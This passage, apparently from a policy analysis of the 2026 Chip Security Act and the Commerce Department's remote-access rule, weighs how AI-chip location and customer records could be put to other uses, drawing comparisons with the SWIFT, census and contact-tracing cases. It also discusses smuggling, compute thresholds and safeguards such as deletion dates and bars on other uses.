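| The rules reach smaller users than they did in 2026 | 70% | A threshold that rises as fast as chips improve, with no new duty to report customers |
| Officials use the records against a firm or country in a dispute that is not about AI chips | 50% | An audit that finds no such use |
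| The administration that takes office in 2029 uses older records for a purpose nobody announced when companies created them | 50% | Deletion of the older records before 2029, or an audit that finds no such use |
| Officials use the records to single out individuals for persecution | 2% | One documented case would show that this estimate was too low |

The predictions about officials could be correct even if nothing appeared in the news, since the Treasury's use of SWIFT messages stayed secret for almost five years. To test the predictions, an auditor would have to check who had asked for the records.

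### Access by other agencies

Police in Singapore and Western Australia obtained contact-tracing data under powers that predated the apps, and ICE obtained tax addresses under an old exception in the tax code. Agencies could also use existing powers to obtain chip records. The June text of the Chip Security Act, as the House Rules Committee printed it, states that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to limit the enforcement powers other agencies already have.

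If tax investigators suspected a Texas company of hiding income by buying servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, they could subpoena Nvidia for the location of the subsidiary's chips. If Commerce kept its own record, they could also ask the Commerce Secretary, who may release such information in the national interest. Under *United States v. Miller*, the company would have little constitutional protection for records that Nvidia keeps about it. *Carpenter v. United States* would probably not help, because a chip's location in a data centre does not reveal a person's movements.

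In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office examined a clause that would require even companies without an export licence to answer Commerce's requests for information. The office expected those companies to have the information readily available, so investigators with subpoena power could ask for it without waiting for Commerce to build a registry.

Many of these requests would be reasonable, and some would help solve crimes. The main counterexample is COVIDSafe. Australian police never used its data because the law expressly overrode their other powers, but the June text has no such clause.

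### Refusal of service

Banks near the Mexican border closed accounts when the risk of a penalty outweighed the profit, and cloud companies will face a similar choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, requires data centres to check customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or firms in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that crosses the threshold later also needs a licence, so it must keep checking for ownership changes after customers sign up.

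The threshold applies to all such customers together, so an operator could turn away a small customer because of how much the others rent. Suppose a data centre in Johor already rents 750 H200s to Chinese-owned firms, for a total of about 11.9 million TPP. A small animation studio in Penang, whose parent company is in Shenzhen, wants to rent a server with eight more, which would bring the total to just over 12 million. The operator could apply for a licence, but if the studio's rent didn't cover the cost, it would be cheaper to turn the studio away.

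Many operators will probably stay well below the limit in case they have misjudged a customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. Some may find it simpler to have no such customers. A hurried operator may judge customers by their owners' names or nationalities, although the rule depends on where companies have their headquarters.

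Only refusals that the rule does not require would confirm the prediction. The Commerce Department wants to keep large amounts of computing power from Chinese companies, so a refusal above the threshold would be ordinary enforcement.

### The threshold and who it covers

The Nvidia H100 is older than the H200 but has the same peak speed, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,830. The table shows how many H100s a single customer would need to exceed the current threshold of 12,000,000 and three lower ones, and who would probably rent that many.

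| Threshold in TPP | H100s needed | Who would enter the record |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 (current) | 758 | Large AI developers and companies that resell computing power |
| 1,200,000 (a tenth) | 76 | Well-funded start-ups and national research centres |
| 120,000 (a hundredth) | 8 | A university laboratory or small firm that rents one server |
| 12,000 (a thousandth) | 1 | Anyone who rents a single chip, including a student |

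The current threshold applies to a data centre's Chinese-owned customers combined, so operators' files already include small firms. A threshold for individual customers would determine whose names reach the government. At a hundredth of the current number, the record would mostly cover ordinary businesses and researchers, and at a thousandth it would include private individuals.

A fixed TPP threshold would cover ever smaller users as chips improve, just as inflation has made the Treasury's $10,000 threshold for cash reports cover ever smaller payments in real terms since 1972. If chipmakers sold a chip ten times as fast as the H100, a customer would need only 76 to exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

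Evasion could also push officials to lower the threshold, which applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network. A company in Beijing might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without exceeding it. Banks deal with a similar trick by adding together a customer's deposits at different branches. To do the same for chips rented from different cloud companies, officials would need those companies to pool their customer lists.

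But thresholds do not always fall. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal that would have sharply lowered the threshold for identifying people who send money across US borders and applied the rules to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The January 2026 chip rule relaxed controls on sales to China. Operators can also use the public comment period to ask for a higher threshold.

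The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, is a poor comparison for the 2026 threshold because it concerned buyers' promises not to pass on chips or computing power outside a group of friendly countries. The 2026 threshold determines when serving Chinese-owned customers requires a licence. The 2025 rule required some buyers' certifications to reach Commerce before export only above 253,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That is about 16,000 H100s, or 21 times the 2026 threshold.

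Officials can also widen a record by adding fields. In the month it dropped the cross-border proposal, FinCEN proposed changes to the information banks collect on the owners of business customers, including how often banks collect it and the owners' immigration status (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). *Data Collection Push Signals New Era For Bank Compliance*, written by Faegre Drinker lawyers for Law360, treats an executive order on bank data and a special FinCEN order covering Minnesota as possible signs of a wider shift. For cloud companies, the equivalent might be a new field for the nationality of a customer's staff, or extra reporting in one country.

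The chance that Commerce cuts the number itself by 2031 is perhaps 35 per cent. The 70 per cent in the first table is higher because it also includes faster chips and new reporting duties.

### Pressure on firms and countries

The November rule already sorts customers by nationality, openly and for a stated reason. The past cases suggest that the same records will also be used in other disputes, such as those over tariffs or a firm's politics.

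Commerce could do this without new legislation. The Secretary can add any country to the five that now need licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned that Commerce will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. Records showing which data centres serve Chinese-owned firms would support such a penalty. They could also give American negotiators leverage on an unrelated subject.

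Canada's account freezes show how quickly officials could act against a firm. Police there sent banks a list of names to match against their customer records, and an official could do the same with cloud companies. If those companies had already recorded each customer's ultimate parent, the official could name a country instead of listing customers.

But the Commerce Department can already put pressure on a foreign company without these records by placing it on the Entity List, which restricts what exporters may sell to it. Chip records would mainly show officials where the company gets its computing power and whom to call to cut it off. Large companies can also hire lawyers and lobby Congress, which refugees and tax filers could not easily do.

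### Use by a later government

The tax and Medicaid cases show that an election can be enough to change how officials use a record. Chip policy has changed even faster. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, four months after the Biden administration issued it. It relaxed some controls in January 2026 and tightened others in November. A company that hands over its customer list cannot know which policy will apply to the list in three years.

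A new interpretation of the law can also turn old records into evidence. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule contains contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those assertions stand, customer records that operators kept under their previous understanding of the law could be used to prove violations.

Some later uses might be popular. Rehman wants Commerce to keep the chip record partly so it could help verify a future AI treaty. A government that signed such a treaty might use the record to find every large cluster of chips. If Congress debated and approved this use, Koops would probably not call it function creep. Firms that supplied the data only to prevent smuggling might still feel misled.

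Foreign governments could obtain records too. The data centre in Johor keeps its customer files in Malaysia, where officials could demand them. SWIFT's messages similarly came under American law because SWIFT kept copies in Virginia.

### Why persecution is unlikely

Dutch officials had every resident's home address and, after 1941, a mark showing who was Jewish. A record of customers who rent hundreds of chips lists mostly office and data centre addresses and does not show religion, so an official trying to find members of a religious or political group would learn almost nothing from it.

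The risk would rise if the rules covered people who rent a single chip, the records included their nationality and home address, and those records passed to a government that wanted to find these people. The 2024 identity proposal would have met the first condition and part of the second, since it covered the names and addresses of foreign customers of any size. Even then, a repressive government could usually learn more from phone and bank records. Cloud records would add the most information about people who used the internet carefully but had to give a real name to rent a server, such as exiles running a news site.

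The 2 per cent estimate therefore applies only while the records are limited to large users. If Congress or Commerce adopted identity checks for all foreign customers, a reasonable estimate might be 5 to 10 per cent over a decade, mostly because more governments would have a reason to ask for the records.

### The dispute over surveillance

Supporters of the Chip Security Act deny that it would create surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Timed signals would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not show what it was computing. The group adds that operators already collect more revealing data, such as power consumption, which can show when a company is training a model.

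Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, Autumn Dorsey makes a similar case in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), arguing that the bill preserves privacy because companies only have to detect and report possible diversions.

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, objected in March 2026 to a version of the Chip Security Act that mentioned "workload verification methods". In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, he warned that foreign customers would fear having to reveal what they ran on American chips, and that Chinese companies could then advertise their own chips as "tracking-free".

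The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, writing about the original 2025 bills, was more worried that hackers might exploit a flaw in the tracking mechanism to locate sensitive chips or switch them off. It compared the plan with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. An AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

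#### Testing the supporters' claims

The claim that data stays with companies is accurate for routine reporting under the bill, but it omits the clause that lets Commerce keep its own record of every exported chip's location and end user. That clause was already in the March 2026 text, two months before Dorsey's article. Commerce might choose not to use the clause.

Even without that clause, leaving the data with companies would protect it only weakly. American investigators can search the records of thousands of banks by sending out a name, and the Treasury obtained large batches of payment messages from a single source, SWIFT. Nvidia could end up in much the same position as SWIFT, holding chip location data for many countries. The power data that operators already collect would be no safer, because officials could ask for that too.

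Nvidia has already given its monitoring software a new use. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool that lets customers monitor their chips' performance, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Less than a year later, it decided to make the software compulsory for newer cloud companies abroad to combat smuggling. Nvidia announced the change openly, but no legislature debated it.

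The government would at least have few people to watch the data. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the March version would require about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031, so constant monitoring of every chip is unlikely. But a small staff would not prevent bulk disclosure, since the IRS sent 47,289 addresses to a single ICE employee.

#### Testing the opponents' claims

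The cases give more support to the fear of workload reporting. Congress first made banks report large cash payments, and 22 years later it authorised reports on any suspicious transaction. The 2024 cloud proposal included the equivalent step from the start, pairing identity checks with reports on some training runs.

The November rule also gives operators a reason to ask what customers are computing, because it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese-owned retailer could rent 1,000 H100s without a licence if it used them only for recommendations, but not if it used them to train a chatbot. An operator that relied on the exemption would want evidence of how the chips were used, and a careful one would keep it on file.

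The June text no longer mentions workload verification, possibly because of the industry's objections, but the text's broader clauses could still lead to workload checks. There is about an even chance that by 2031 American law will require cloud companies to report some customers' workloads. Congress might well adopt such a requirement openly, to oversee powerful AI models.

In nearly all the cases, the people who misused records had permission, a legal order or control of the state, which gives little support to the fear of hackers. But most of the older records were on paper, so the cases cannot show whether a tracking mechanism would be secure. The June text directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it develops stronger mechanisms, and does not direct it to require physical changes to chips.

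The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also points out that a chip in Singapore might belong to an American cloud company or a Chinese shell company, so location alone is not very informative. Officials who agree will want to know the end user as well, which could lead to more data collection.

### The cost of keeping no records

Without records, the government would find it harder to stop smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. It also reports that Chinese authorities have used advanced AI chips in systems that track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. It does not show how many of the chips in those systems were smuggled, but failing to record where chips go may also lead to persecution.

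Occasional inspections are easy to fool. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which prosecutors allege that smugglers set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A signal from the chip itself would have been harder to fake than a label. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

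Officials who cannot tell honest buyers from smugglers may restrict whole countries. The November rule does this to Malaysia and four other countries, where even an honest university now generally needs a licence to import advanced chips. Reliable location checks could let Commerce relax such rules, and the June text calls for the department to consider doing so. Better records could therefore reduce one form of discrimination by nationality, even though sorting by ownership increases another.

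Checking locations would be cheap compared with the value of the smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The software update might cost less than a million dollars.

A list of buyers alone would catch fewer smugglers. Erich Grunewald, a researcher, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, then relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company would appear in the record as a lawful owner until it vanished. Like the German radicals who never registered their weapons, smugglers will not report their final customers. Flynn would rather give the Bureau of Industry and Security more staff and money,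 which would help with investigations, but inspectors would still have to find out where the chips were.

The benefits come mainly from knowing where large numbers of chips are. Recording everyone who rents a single server would do much less to stop smuggling and would expose far more people.

### Safeguards for the records

Leaving records with companies protects against misuse best when many companies hold them, as with the sales records of American gun dealers. Cloud operators could likewise each keep their own customer files, and officials could ask about one named customer at a time. This safeguard would fail if Nvidia collected the files centrally, or if officials could send the same request to every operator at once, as FinCEN does with banks. Requiring operators to tell customers about requests, with exceptions for active investigations, would make bulk requests harder to hide.

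Coarse location, to within 20 to 50 miles, would usually be enough for export control. The census tables for Japanese Americans became more useful to the army as they covered smaller areas, which is a reason to keep chip locations coarse. But coarse location would protect customers very little if the same record named the end user, because a company's address is easy to look up. The June text sets no limit on how precise the location may be.

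Leaving workloads out of the records would follow Seltzer and Anderson's advice not to collect a dangerous attribute. Germany's Corona-Warn-App is the best evidence for this approach, since its operators had no names to give the police. The safeguard could still fail as it did in the Netherlands, where the occupiers used the existing register to collect the missing information. Officials could likewise use a list of chip holders to find out whom to ask about workloads. Operators could also infer some activity from power readings unless they deleted them quickly.

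Deletion dates limit how much data a later government can inherit. The EU made the Treasury delete unextracted SWIFT messages after five years, and Singapore eventually deleted almost all of its contact-tracing data. For chips, Commerce could keep the record of each chip's current holder and delete records of earlier holders after five years, which would leave time for most smuggling investigations. Commerce would also have to restrict downloads, because it cannot reliably delete copies it has not tracked. ICE, for example, had trouble finding every copy of the Medicaid file.

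A statutory bar on other uses would protect the records better than any promise from officials. Australia's COVIDSafe law worked because it overrode every inconsistent law, and the 1929 census act protected individual answers until Congress suspended it in 1942. A similar clause for chips might read: "Despite any other law, no person may use or disclose these records except to investigate the illegal diversion of chips." An exception for serious crimes could list the offences, as Singapore's did. A later Congress could still repeal the clause, and prosecutors could read exceptions into it, as they did in Germany. Criminal penalties and a right for affected customers to sue would make the clause harder to ignore.

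An expiry date would make Congress decide whether the records were still needed. The wartime power to share census answers lapsed in 1947, and the old protections returned. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that chip location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips. If that policy ended, a registry with no expiry date could remain available for other uses. Congress might renew the law without much debate, so it would help to require a public report on every outside request for the records before each vote.

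The June text has no deletion date or expiry date. It requires four reviews of the tracking mechanisms, starting two years after the law takes effect, but they cover only what Commerce should add or improve. Koops recommends regular assessments to catch function creep. To do that, the reviews would also have to cover what Commerce should stop collecting.
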